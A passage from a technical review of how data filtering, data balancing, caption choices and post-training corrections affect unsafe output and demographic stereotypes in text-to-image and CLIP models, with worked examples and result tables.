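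The size of the benefit is less certain than the 0.4-point difference between repeated runs suggests. In a separate comparison of five random seeds, the filtered model's average ranged from 14.5 to 19.3 per cent. The table has the same numbers in its first row and first column, which suggests an error, but its overall averages for the filtered and unfiltered models still differ by about 4 points.

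### Which prompts and categories respond

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that contamination is invisible to ordinary users because the unsafe rate on harmless prompts stayed at about 1 per cent. The data rule out a large effect, but a comparison with 1,000 prompts per model would miss an increase from 1 to 2 per cent about half the time. That increase would matter on a service that generates millions of images a day, because it would add 10,000 unsafe images for every million generated from harmless prompts.

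The effect of filtering also varies widely between categories. The table shows the percentage of all outputs that LlavaGuard assigned to six of the nine categories, and the attributable share calculated from it.

| Category | Share of the unsafe training images | Outputs, filtered corpus | Outputs, original corpus | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 40% |
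| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 25% |
| Weapons or substance abuse | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 22% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 9% |
| Hate and humiliation | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | None |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | None |

Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model must be trained on images of nudity to generate it, whereas whether an image shows hate or self-harm depends on the context of the scene, which the text encoder may supply. They recommend strict filtering for visually explicit categories and other measures for the rest.

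The self-harm result has a simpler explanation. Self-harm made up 0.2 per cent of 96,000 unsafe images, or roughly 190 pictures in a corpus of 8 million, so filtering had almost nothing to remove. In the most contaminated corpus, repeated copies raised the count to about 80,000, and self-harm rose to 0.60 per cent of outputs. That is still low, but the model was trained on copies of the same few pictures, so the experiment cannot show what effect many different images of self-harm would have.

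### Quality and cost

Filtering had little effect on image quality. Friedrich and colleagues used each model to generate 30,000 images of everyday scenes from MS COCO captions and compared them with real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, for which lower is better. The filtered model scored 28.1 and the unfiltered one 27.9. The filtered model's images matched their captions equally well and scored only slightly lower on a measure trained on human preferences.

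This is to be expected after removing 1.2 per cent of a corpus. But scores averaged over everyday scenes would not show whether the model had become worse at a few subjects, such as medical illustrations or classical sculpture, whose training images a nudity filter is likely to remove.

Filtering adds computing time. LlavaGuard took about 370 GPU hours to label the 8 million images, roughly three times as many as training one of the models. At the same rate, labeling LAION-2B would take more than 100,000 GPU hours, though a developer has to label a corpus only once and can reuse the labels.

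Large developers already filter their data. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes removing several categories of nude and pornographic material before training, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* also mentions rigorous filtering. Nudity is a sensible priority because it was the category that responded most in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment.

### What remains after filtering

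The filtered model still produced 16.6 per cent unsafe outputs, possibly because LlavaGuard missed some unsafe training images. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues retrained the model on only the images that all four classifiers considered safe. This lowered the unsafe rate to 13.6 per cent, so about a third of the original 20.6 per cent depends on images that at least one classifier flags. The extra filtering discarded another 14.7 per cent of the corpus. LlamaGuard-3 caused nearly all of these additional removals, flagging almost 13 per cent of the corpus.

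The researchers also argue that missed images could not explain the remaining output, since only 1.0 per cent of the images LlavaGuard passed were flagged by at least two of the other three classifiers. That argument is weak on its own, because 1.2 per cent had been enough to add 4 points. The retraining is better evidence, although it cannot rule out unsafe images that all four classifiers miss.

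The remaining unsafe output may also be peculiar to models trained on synthetic images. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues trained a model on 1.5 million real pictures from *MONET* (2026), a curated collection that draws on LAION and other web sources. After they removed everything LlavaGuard flagged, the model's unsafe rate was 23.1 per cent, compared with 15.3 per cent for a model trained on a smaller synthetic corpus filtered the same way.

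One plausible reason for this difference is that FLUX and Midjourney probably produce a narrower and tamer range of scenes than the web contains. Another is that a model trained on photographs generates more photographic images, in which classifiers may detect unsafe content more easily. The experiment did not include an unfiltered version of the real corpus, so the figure of a fifth applies only to synthetic data, and the attributable share for web images is unknown.

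Some of the remaining outputs flagged as unsafe may be safe. A quarter of the way through training, LlavaGuard classified about 33 per cent of outputs as unsafe for both the filtered and the original corpus. The rate then fell by between two fifths and a half, although the data did not change. LlavaGuard most likely misclassified half-formed pictures, and it could make some of the same errors with the finished models. Friedrich and colleagues report no human check of the outputs that would show how many such errors remain.

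### The part played by the text encoder

In the first version of *No Safe Dose*, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the remaining unsafe output mainly to the text encoder, which had been trained on its own web data. Their evidence was that the rate of unsafe output varied with the encoder.

| Text encoder | Filtered corpus | Original corpus |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (the default) | 16.6% | 20.6% |
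| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Filtering lowered the rate by between 3.4 and 4.1 points with every encoder, so its effect depended little on which one was used. Replacing the default encoder with SafeCLIP had a larger effect than filtering. Comparing SafeCLIP with ordinary CLIP, which has the same design, is the fairest test of the safety tuning. On the filtered corpus, SafeCLIP reduced unsafe output by 35 per cent relative to CLIP, while Friedrich and colleagues report a 42 per cent reduction relative to T5-Gemma.

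In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) made this encoder from CLIP using 165,000 sets, each containing a harmless caption, its image, and an unsafe version of each. They trained the encoder to place an unsafe sentence where the original CLIP had placed its harmless counterpart, and to leave harmless sentences where they were. When someone asks for a violent scene, the image network therefore receives something closer to a request for a peaceful one.

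SafeCLIP lowers the rate of unsafe images by encoding requests for violence less accurately. The lower rate does not prove that the ordinary encoder's own associations caused the unsafe images, because an encoder that works correctly should represent such requests accurately. The image network may be just as able to draw the violent scene as before.

In the revised paper, Friedrich and colleagues tested the encoder more directly by removing the direction in T5-Gemma's output that best separated unsafe prompts from safe ones while generating images. The unsafe rate was 15.6 per cent before and 16.8 per cent after, a difference within the margin of error. This shows only that no single direction carries the unsafe meaning, which could be spread across many. The researchers nevertheless now attribute more of the unsafe output to the image network.

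Safety tuning can also make a model perform worse. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) reports that forcing unsafe concepts towards fixed safe targets significantly reduces CLIP's general performance. Its own method, which chooses the closest safe alternative instead, recovers up to 8 per cent in accuracy. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, image quality was almost the same with SafeCLIP as with CLIP, but the images matched their captions slightly less well.

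### Composing unsafe images from safe parts

Friedrich and colleagues favour composition as the explanation for the remaining unsafe output, meaning that the model assembles an unsafe scene from safe parts. Experiments with simple shapes show that diffusion models can combine parts in new ways. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) found that such a model can suddenly start producing new combinations once it has learned each necessary part. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained small models on some combinations of four shapes and eight colours and tested them on the others. With three quarters of the combinations in the training data, the models drew every unseen combination correctly. Training on a wider variety of combinations helped more than adding pictures of combinations the model had already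 seen, which brought no consistent improvement.

The models were much worse at producing parts they had not seen. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they could draw slightly larger ones but failed from 27 pixels upwards. They also struggled with unseen pairings of a shape and a number of objects, getting the shape right only about 10 per cent of the time even when the training data included three quarters of the pairings.

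These results fit the differences between categories. The parts of a violent scene are common in harmless pictures and appear there in many combinations, so filtering out violent images should achieve little, and filtering accounted for 9 per cent of violent output. An unclothed body is harder to assemble from pictures of clothed ones, and filtering accounted for 40 per cent of nudity. This match is suggestive, but Sethi and colleagues studied coloured shapes, and the categories differ in other ways, including how reliably LlavaGuard recognises them.

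The evidence that models compose unsafe images from separate parts is also mostly indirect. Friedrich and colleagues inferred this by ruling out other explanations, but their tests could not exclude unsafe training images that all four classifiers missed, or safe outputs wrongly flagged as unsafe. Nobody has published a direct test, which would also remove some of the suspected parts from the training data, such as all pictures of knives, and check whether violent output falls more than it does after removing an equal number of unrelated pictures.

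If the filtered model produces unsafe images mainly by combining harmless elements, no filter for unsafe images can eliminate them. Removing those elements from the training data as well would leave the model unable to draw ordinary scenes such as a kitchen. The remaining unsafe output is also unpredictable. When the researchers generated 16 images from each of 256 prompts with the filtered model, 57 per cent of the prompts never produced an unsafe image, 2 per cent always did and about 40 per cent sometimes did.

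### Fine-tuning on safe images

After a model's main training, developers usually fine-tune it on a small set of attractive pictures before releasing it. Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 3,000 images that all four classifiers rated safe.

| Unsafe share of the original corpus | Unsafe outputs before fine-tuning | Unsafe outputs after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
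| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

The researchers emphasise that the models stay in the same order and that the gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated narrows only from 9.8 to 6.9 points. For a corpus with the original level of contamination, however, the benefit of filtering shrinks proportionally more, from 4.0 points to 1.3. Filtering then removes a twentieth of the unsafe output instead of a fifth.

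The clean model's rate rose by 8.7 points although neither stage of training contained an image that LlavaGuard considered unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes pictures more realistic and the model more capable, which would fit the idea of composition. Classifier errors could also contribute. When the experiment was repeated with SafeCLIP, long fine-tuning damaged the generated images so that they triggered false alarms. A much shorter run avoided this problem and still raised the rate from 9.2 to 18.6 per cent. The same short run raised the T5-Gemma model's rate from 15.8 to 24.5 per cent, so SafeCLIP kept most of its advantage.

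Harmless fine-tuning can weaken the protection that filtering provides. *SPQR* (2025) found that it can also make models unsafe again after they have been corrected post-training, for example by concept erasure. Developers should therefore measure the unsafe rate of the model they intend to release, since a test before fine-tuning may greatly overstate the benefit of filtering.

### Removing pictures of children

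A model's ability to combine concepts matters most for child sexual abuse material, because even after known abuse images are deleted from the training data, the model can still combine adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children. Child-safety organisations therefore advise developers not to include both in the same training data, and companies including Mistral AI have committed to addressing this risk.

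Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether removing all pictures of children would work. They compared more than 20 automatic methods for finding these pictures, using the image, the caption or both. The best detector found 93.9 per cent of them. If 7 per cent of the images in LAION-2B show children, as in a smaller dataset they studied, this detector would miss about 10 million. It also wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the pictures showing only adults. On the smaller dataset, it removed 27 per cent of all images, nearly four times as many as showed children.

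The researchers then trained models on filtered and unfiltered data. They could not legally or ethically test for abuse imagery, so they used a harmless stand-in involving children. Filtering made the stand-in harder to generate, but *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that a determined user could still generate it. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering offers limited protection when a company keeps the model's weights private and none when it publishes them. The stand-in cannot measure the risk of abuse imagery exactly, but it does show that filtering did not remove the underlying ability.

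Filtering also changed pictures that had nothing to do with abuse. Women drawn for the prompt "mother" looked older, and models trained on one of the two datasets were worse at drawing playgrounds. A filter with fewer false alarms prevented some of these changes but caused others, so wrongly removed pictures were not the only cause. Filters can thus change who appears in a model's images, a problem that also affects attempts to balance data. In most of Creţu and colleagues' comparisons, a standard measure of image quality did not change significantly. The similar scores in *No Safe Dose* are therefore weak evidence that filtering harmed no particular subject, and a developer should also compare pictures of subjects that often appear alongside the removed material.

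## Balancing data to weaken stereotypes

Developers can try to weaken a stereotype by balancing the corpus, which means dropping some image-text pairs, repeating others, or weighting pairs differently in the training loss. They cannot filter a stereotype out as they would unsafe images, because it can come from pairs that are individually harmless.

### Who appears, and with what

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of imbalance. Representation bias concerns how often a group appears at all, compared with a target that the developer chooses:

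representation bias = |target share of the group − its actual share|

Association bias concerns what the group appears with:

association bias = |share of the group's pairs that show an occupation − share of all other pairs that show it|

When there are several groups and occupations, each bias is the largest value across them. For example, an invented corpus might contain 1,000 image-text pairs that each show one person.

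| | Nurse | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Men | 20 | 580 | 600 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If the target is an even split between women and men, the representation bias is 10 percentage points. Nurses make up 20 per cent of the women and 3.3 per cent of the men, so the association bias is 16.7 points. Correcting one bias does not necessarily correct the other. If a developer repeated random pictures of women until women made up half the corpus, 20 per cent of the women would still be nurses.

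Removing both biases while keeping 100 nurses in every 1,000 pairs requires 50 nurses and 450 others of each gender. Each pair's weight is then the number of pairs wanted in its group divided by the number present.

| Pairs | Present | Wanted | Weight | Left if the developer only drops pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, nurse | 80 | 50 | 0.63 | 20 |
| Men, nurse | 20 | 50 | 2.50 | 20 |
| Women, other | 320 | 450 | 1.41 | 320 |
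| Men, other | 580 | 450 | 0.78 | 320 |

Each picture of a male nurse now counts two and a half times, but there are still only 20 of them, so the model may learn the details of those particular pictures. Dropping pairs avoids large weights but loses almost a third of the corpus and makes nurses rarer.

A real corpus involves many occupations and overlapping groups, and some combinations hardly occur, so exact weights may not exist. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues developed an algorithm called multi-modal moment matching (M4) to find approximate ones. It looks for a weight q for each pair such that

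average of q × (s − π) × y ≈ 0 for every group and occupation

average of q × (s − π) ≈ 0 for every group

Here s is 1 if the pair shows the group and 0 if not, π is the group's target share, and y is 1 if the pair shows the occupation and 0 if not. In the last column of the table, each female nurse contributes 0.5 to the first sum and each male nurse −0.5, so the 40 nurses cancel out. M4 keeps the weights as equal as possible and penalises any remaining imbalance. The researchers then used each weight as the probability of keeping a pair. This removed only about 10 per cent of the corpus, probably because many web pictures show no people.

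### Balanced data early, late or throughout

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs from WebLI, Google's collection of web images with alt text. Some models trained only on the original data, some only on balanced data, and the rest switched from one to the other after 10 or 90 per cent of training. They also varied the sizes of the model and its vectors, and ran each set-up with three random seeds.

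One study measured representation bias by comparing the probabilities that models assigned to "man" and "woman" for 8,000 ImageNet pictures, most of which show no people. A model with no such bias would give both words the same average probability. Training on balanced data brought the averages closer together, and the data used last had the most effect, even when it made up only a tenth of training. Fine-tuning on balanced data is therefore an effective way to reduce representation bias. Likewise, a developer who balances the main corpus and then fine-tunes on skewed pictures could lose most of the benefit.

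Association bias changed more slowly. The researchers compared how strongly the models linked photographs of men and of women to each occupation. Balanced data weakened these links roughly in proportion to the time a model spent on it, whether early or late in training. Longer training on the original data strengthened them. Association bias may change more slowly because occupational stereotypes involve many separate words and kinds of picture, whereas a few updates can shift a general preference for the word "man". A developer who wants to weaken stereotypes should therefore balance the data from the start.

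The balanced models recognised men and women about as well as the other models did, so their lower bias did not come from losing the ability to tell the two apart.

Balancing occupations leaves indirect links in place, such as the link between pilots and men through machinery. To break these links, the researchers used a language model to list 42 objects and settings that might connect gender with occupations, including briefcases, tools and scrubs. M4 then removed their correlation with gender too. Balancing these proxies as well reduced representation bias further, especially in models with large vectors and long training, but made association bias worse than balancing occupations alone. The researchers think the extra constraints conflicted with the original ones, since M4 could not satisfy all of them at once. They also warn that balancing an incomplete list of proxies can in theory strengthen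 an indirect link.

The same limit appeared in a much simpler test, on census records of 48,842 people. A classifier trained on the original records predicted high incomes for men and women at rates 18.6 percentage points apart. Balancing the records with M4 reduced the gap only to 9.1 points, perhaps because other columns still carried information about sex.

### The effect on quality

Balanced CLIP models were better on average at classifying pictures but worse at matching pictures with captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced both changes to a side effect of balancing with M4, which had removed about a quarter of the adults that an object detector found in the images. Few ImageNet pictures show people, so a model tested on them benefits from seeing more objects in training. In MS COCO, a standard retrieval test, about 40 per cent of the pictures have captions that mention people,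 so seeing fewer people in training hurts retrieval. The researchers found the same two changes when they randomly removed image-text pairs with people, without balancing the data.

They could avoid most of this by keeping the pairs and replacing words such as "female" and "gentlemen" in the captions with "person" or "people". That experiment measured quality, so it does not show how much neutral captions would weaken a stereotype.

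Better data and a newer design also seemed to remove the drawback. The researchers trained two versions of SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different loss function, on 10 billion examples from which they had removed poorly matching pairs. They then showed each model pictures of a random man and a random woman and asked which was, for instance, the nurse. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the probabilities of choosing the man and the woman for the most biased occupation.

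| Photographs | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

Balancing removed between 12 and 28 per cent of the largest gap. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0 to 77.5 per cent, and the share of COCO pictures with a correct caption among the top five results rose from 86.0 to 87.1 per cent. The comparison used only one model of each kind, so gains this small could be due to chance, but neither score fell. The balancing included the proxies, which had made association bias worse in the CLIP experiments, so balancing occupations alone might have reduced the gaps further.

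### Choosing which near-duplicate to keep

Developers often delete near-identical pictures to save computing time, which gives them another chance to change who appears in the data. SemDeDup sorts images into clusters by their CLIP vectors, finds groups of near-duplicates within each cluster, and keeps only the image in each group that is furthest from the cluster's centre. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) changes only which image is kept. It compares each image with descriptions of 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. It then finds the description that the images already kept in the cluster match least well, and keeps the near-duplicate that best matches that description. Because it tracks these matches separately for each cluster, extra pictures of female nurses in one cluster cannot make up for a lack of female doctors in another.

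They used each method to cut LAION-400M in half, then trained a CLIP model on each subset and on the full corpus. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each model's recognition rates differed between groups across 52 classes of people, such as occupations.

| Gap in recognition | Full corpus | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine appearance, average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
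| Masculine and feminine appearance, worst class | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin, average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |

Ordinary deduplication (SemDeDup) increased the average gender gap. FairDeDup undid a little under half of that increase but widened the gap between middle-aged and younger people. In searches for captions such as "a photo of a smart person", the most over-represented racial group exceeded its fair share by about 54 per cent with the full corpus, 49 per cent with SemDeDup and 45 per cent with FairDeDup. General accuracy hardly changed.

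These effects are modest and come from one model per corpus. Training length also confounds the comparison with the full corpus. Every model made 16 passes through its data, so the models with half the data had half the training, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that longer training strengthens associations. The comparison between SemDeDup and FairDeDup is fairer because both models trained on half the data.

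FairDeDup can only choose among pictures in the same cluster. If male and female dancers fall into separate clusters, it cannot balance them against each other. It also uses CLIP to identify who is in a picture, so CLIP's own stereotypes can influence the choice. Its main attraction is that it adds little computation, because choosing the images took about an hour on one machine with 32 processors and the developer would have deleted half the corpus anyway.

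### Changing the captions

Developers increasingly replace alt text with machine-written captions, which might change a stereotype even if the pictures stay the same. Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, gave the same million LAION images different captions and continued training Stable Diffusion 1.1 on each version. They then generated 100 images for each of 150 occupations. Men made up 68 per cent of the people in the training images and 52 per cent of the people in images the model generated before the extra training.

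| Training captions | Men in the captions | Men in the generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Original LAION text | 41% | 62% |
| Long machine-written captions | 68% | 70% |
| Machine-written captions of random length | 67% | 70% |

Since the images were identical, the 8-point difference between the models must come from the captions or from chance variation in training. But the images seem to have mattered more than the captions, as Brack and colleagues also suspect. The original LAION captions mentioned men less often than women, yet training on them still made the model draw more men.

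Neither the training images nor their captions reliably predict the share of men a model generates for an individual occupation. In the supplement to *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, fewer than 30 per cent of the psychologists in the training images and captions are men, compared with about 80 per cent of the generated ones. The researchers suggest that the million training images contained too few psychologists to change what the model had already learned. This is a weakness of continued training as a test, because the original corpus and the text encoder still influence the output. The experiment also compared existing kinds of caption and did not try to balance them.

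Newer training data has not removed the problem. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated images of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. Depending on the model, the average share of women was between 20 and 46 percentage points below their share of the American workforce. The skew grew from version 1.5 to SDXL, then shrank somewhat in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. That model was the first to use machine-written captions, but so much else changed between releases that the captions may not explain the improvement.

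### Filters that change who is shown

Filtering data for reasons other than balance can create an imbalance that the developer then has to correct. In 2022, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* described this happening when the company removed sexual and violent images. OpenAI had set its filters to miss as little as possible, so they deleted about 5 per cent of the dataset, most of it harmless. The word "woman" became 14 per cent less frequent in the captions and "man" 6 per cent less frequent. For the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on the unfiltered data generated images of mostly men, and one trained on the filtered data generated images of almost only men.

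OpenAI suggested that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often and that the filters might be biased. The overall loss of women seems too small to explain the change in generated images of CEOs. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common at first, filtering would have reduced the share of "woman" only from 50 to 47.8 per cent. The filters may have removed more women from business pictures than from others, or the generation settings may have exaggerated a small change. OpenAI did not publish the counts needed to tell.

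Its remedy was to reweight the images that remained. A classifier looks at an image and estimates the probability that it came from the unfiltered dataset rather than the filtered one, and the weight is

weight = probability of unfiltered ÷ probability of filtered

With the shares above, pictures of women would receive a weight of 50 ÷ 47.8, or about 1.05, and pictures of men about 0.96. The method works only if the classifier is imprecise, because a perfect one would identify every image the filter deletes and give all the surviving images the same weight. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that picks up broad categories.

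After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1 per cent of their original values. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples. Reweighting restores the original proportions, including the surplus of male CEOs, so it prevents filtering from adding bias but does not balance the corpus.

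For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual images. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says this enlarged the training data and reduced the bias against generating women. It also reports that an early version sometimes produced suggestive images from innocent prompts, especially of women. A looser filter can keep more images of women in the data, including more that sexualise them, but the card does not measure how much the filters contributed to either result.

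Quality filters can also change who appears in the data. The CLIP filter that Hong and colleagues reran on CommonPool widened the surplus of men, but its effect depended on age. Among people who looked younger than 20, pictures of girls and women passed more often than pictures of boys and men, and the pattern reversed among people who looked older. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words. Image-text pairs from many non-Western websites also passed less often, even in some comparisons restricted to English text.

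The filter may also add association bias. Captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also mentioned men, and captions with "queen" or "valentines" passed more often when they also mentioned women. Chance probably exaggerates these differences, because Hong and colleagues chose the words with the largest ones, and some words may have occurred in little more than 100 captions. The differences might also come from the websites, since some groups may appear more often on sites with carefully written alt text. Whatever the cause, filtering changes the corpus's proportions, and an investigator who has both versions can check whether a skew existed before filtering.

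Standard benchmarks can hide the losses caused by restricting training data to English. *No Filter* (2024) compared models trained on a billion quality-filtered image-text pairs, either with English text only or from around the world. The English-only model did slightly better on ImageNet (67.0 per cent against 66.3) and found the right caption for a COCO picture more often (56.7 per cent against 52.8). It did worse on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from many countries and income levels (46.1 per cent against 48.3). A developer who chose a filter by its ImageNet and COCO scores would therefore choose the English-only one, which excludes more of the world.

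## Correcting the model after training

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still change the finished one, for example by fine-tuning on balanced data late in training or swapping in a safety-tuned text encoder such as SafeCLIP. Most post-hoc corrections need less computation. They usually alter caption or image vectors in CLIP models, and they alter either the weights or the image-generation steps in text-to-image models. A corrected model's behaviour may no longer match the corpus it learned from, so an investigator tracing an association should measure the uncorrected version if it is available.

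### Subtracting a direction from the embeddings

If a CLIP model places the caption "nurse" closer to women, part of the caption's vector points along the direction that separates women from men. Projection subtracts that part. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, find the direction with prompts that describe only the unwanted attribute, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". The vectors of these prompts form the columns of a matrix A, which gives the projection matrix

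P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

The corrected caption vector is P₀z, where z is the original vector. The identity matrix I leaves z unchanged, and the second term computes how much of z lies along the unwanted directions.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the first coordinate runs from men (negative) to women (positive), and the second measures how medical something is. A has a single column, (1, 0), and P₀ sets the first coordinate of every caption to zero, so the caption "nurse" changes from (0.28, 0.96) to (0, 0.96).

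| Photograph | Vector | Similarity to "nurse" before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Male nurse | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Before the correction, a search for "nurse" ranks the photograph of the woman first, and afterwards the two photographs tie. But the correction also gives the captions "female nurse" and "male nurse" the same direction, so a search for either returns both photographs.

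In a real model, a few prompts describe gender only roughly. These prompts also describe a person, so projection removes some of that shared meaning too. Chuang and colleagues tested projection on recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, where gender is a misleading clue. They measured the gap between the model's average accuracy and its accuracy for the group it handled worst. With a large encoder, plain projection widened the gap slightly, from 14.9 to 15.9 percentage points. With a smaller encoder, the published gap rises from 6.4 to 25.0 points, but the same results appear under a different test, which suggests a copying error.

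They address this by calibrating the matrix with pairs of captions that should mean the same thing once gender is removed, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". The calibrated matrix stays close to P₀ while bringing the two captions in each pair close together. The method narrowed the gaps to 10.1 and 2.2 points, and it needs no images, labels or training.

### Learning the correction

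*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) introduced a method that places a few trainable vectors in front of each sensitive caption and leaves the CLIP model unchanged. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict each person's gender or race from the similarity scores between faces and captions. Training adjusts the added vectors until the adversary predicts poorly, while the usual image-text loss keeps captions close to the right pictures. The method requires a set of faces with gender or race labels.

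SANER, a method from 2025, does not use those labels. It trains a small extra layer on the text encoder, using captions in which words such as "woman" are replaced with "person". The layer learns to place each neutral caption equally far from its female and male versions. Once trained, SANER leaves captions that state a gender unchanged, so a search for "female nurse" still works.

### The same correction on models from different corpora

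Al Sahili and colleagues tested calibrated projection, which they call Bias Prompts, along with Prompt Array and SANER. They ran Bias Prompts on both the OpenAI and OpenCLIP models whose biases they had already compared, but ran the other two methods only on the OpenCLIP models. They say those two methods need gradients from the text encoder, and they treat these gradients as unavailable for OpenAI's models, although OpenAI has published the weights.

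The table gives the results of Bias Prompts on FairFace portraits. Skew is the relative difference between groups in how often the model labels their faces as criminal.

| Training corpus and encoder | Gender skew | Racial skew | Faces labelled criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, small | 1.19 → 0.11 | 1.81 → 2.95 | 8% → 28% |
| OpenAI, large | 0.23 → 1.09 | 5.28 → 0.98 | 13% → 30% |
| LAION-400M, small | 0.45 → 0.47 | 1.64 → 1.75 | 6% → 14% |
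| LAION-400M, large | 2.18 → 0.12 | 2.76 → 4.31 | 3% → 9% |
| LAION-2B, small | 1.07 → 0.59 | 1.30 → 1.95 | 5% → 17% |
| LAION-2B, large | 2.65 → 0.79 | 4.02 → 6.84 | 3% → 14% |

The two large models trained on 400 million pairs show the clearest difference between corpora. Bias Prompts almost eliminated gender skew in the LAION model but increased it nearly fivefold in the OpenAI model. On the PATA pictures of people in everyday scenes, gender skew also fell in the LAION model, from 3.10 to 0.21, and rose in the OpenAI model, from 0.20 to 3.47. The OpenAI model had little gender skew to begin with, so the correction may have overshot.

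More worryingly, the last column shows that the share of faces labelled criminal at least doubled in every model. For the small OpenAI model, with equal numbers of men and women, the figures imply that the rates for the two genders rose from about 5 and 11 per cent to about 27 and 30 per cent. Judged by skew alone, this would be the method's greatest success, but the corrected model treats men and women more equally because it labels far more of both as criminals.

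In their abstract, Al Sahili and colleagues recommend Prompt Array and SANER for reducing racial skew in OpenCLIP models. On FairFace, SANER reduced the racial skew in crime labels in all four models. Prompt Array reduced it in both models trained on LAION-400M but increased it in both trained on LAION-2B. On PATA, Prompt Array increased the skew in all four models, though only marginally in one, and SANER increased it in three. The researchers had trained Prompt Array on FairFace faces, which may have improved its results on that dataset. They advise developers to tune a correction again for each model, and their results also suggest testing it on photographs from a different source.

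### Switching off features inside the model

Projection removes a direction described in words. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, instead look for the parts of the model's own representation that respond to gender, age or race. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. The network then rebuilds the vector from those features. It has eight times as many features as the vector has dimensions.

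They train the autoencoder on faces or captions without demographic labels. They then use labels to find features that are active for at least 90 per cent of one group's examples but don't reach that threshold for any other group. For each group, they pick the feature with the strongest average response, set it to zero and rebuild the vector. Finally, they mix the result with the original:

corrected vector = α × rebuilt vector + (1 − α) × original vector

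The strength α runs from 0 to 1. The table shows its effect on a CLIP model when either the image vectors or the caption vectors were corrected. Accuracy is measured on ImageNette, a test with ten easily recognised kinds of object. Gender skew is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the over-represented gender's share of the top 1,000 faces and its fair share. A skew of 18.8 means that gender makes up about 60 per cent of the faces, and 10.6 means about 56 per cent.

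| Strength α | Accuracy, images corrected | Gender skew, images corrected | Accuracy, captions corrected | Gender skew, captions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 18.8 | 99.1% | 16.7 |
| 0.4 | 99.0% | 16.2 | 99.1% | 8.7 |
| 0.6 | 97.5% | 14.2 | 98.5% | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 88.6% | 11.7 | 96.3% | 9.2 |
| 1.0 | 59.1% | 10.6 | 87.8% | 13.2 |

With corrected images, skew falls steadily as the correction gets stronger, but raising the strength from 0.6 to 1.0 lowers accuracy by 38 points while reducing skew by another 3.6. With corrected captions, skew is lowest at 0.6 and then rises, so the strongest correction gives both higher skew and lower accuracy than 0.6. An and colleagues chose 0.6 for most of their experiments. However, the accuracy test has only ten easy classes and may miss damage at lower strengths. Small differences in skew also mean little, because the two versions' scores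 differ by 2.1 at zero strength, where both should be the original model.

A control experiment raises a larger doubt about the image correction. At full strength, switching off the gender features gave a gender skew of 10.5, compared with 10.6 for randomly chosen features. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore have come from passing the vectors through the autoencoder, which blurs them, rather than from removing gender. The method was more specific for the other attributes. Age skew was 72.7 with the age features switched off and 90.1 with random features switched off. For race, the corresponding figures were 43.5 and 57.6. In the text encoder, switching off gender features affected gender bias but had little effect on bias by age or race.

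The researchers also corrected the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5, a chat model. At a correction strength of 0.6, the share of questions on which its answers differed significantly between pictures of men and women fell from 62 to 50 per cent, with no loss on a general benchmark. At full strength, the share fell to 41 per cent, but the benchmark score dropped by a fifth.

### Correcting only some queries

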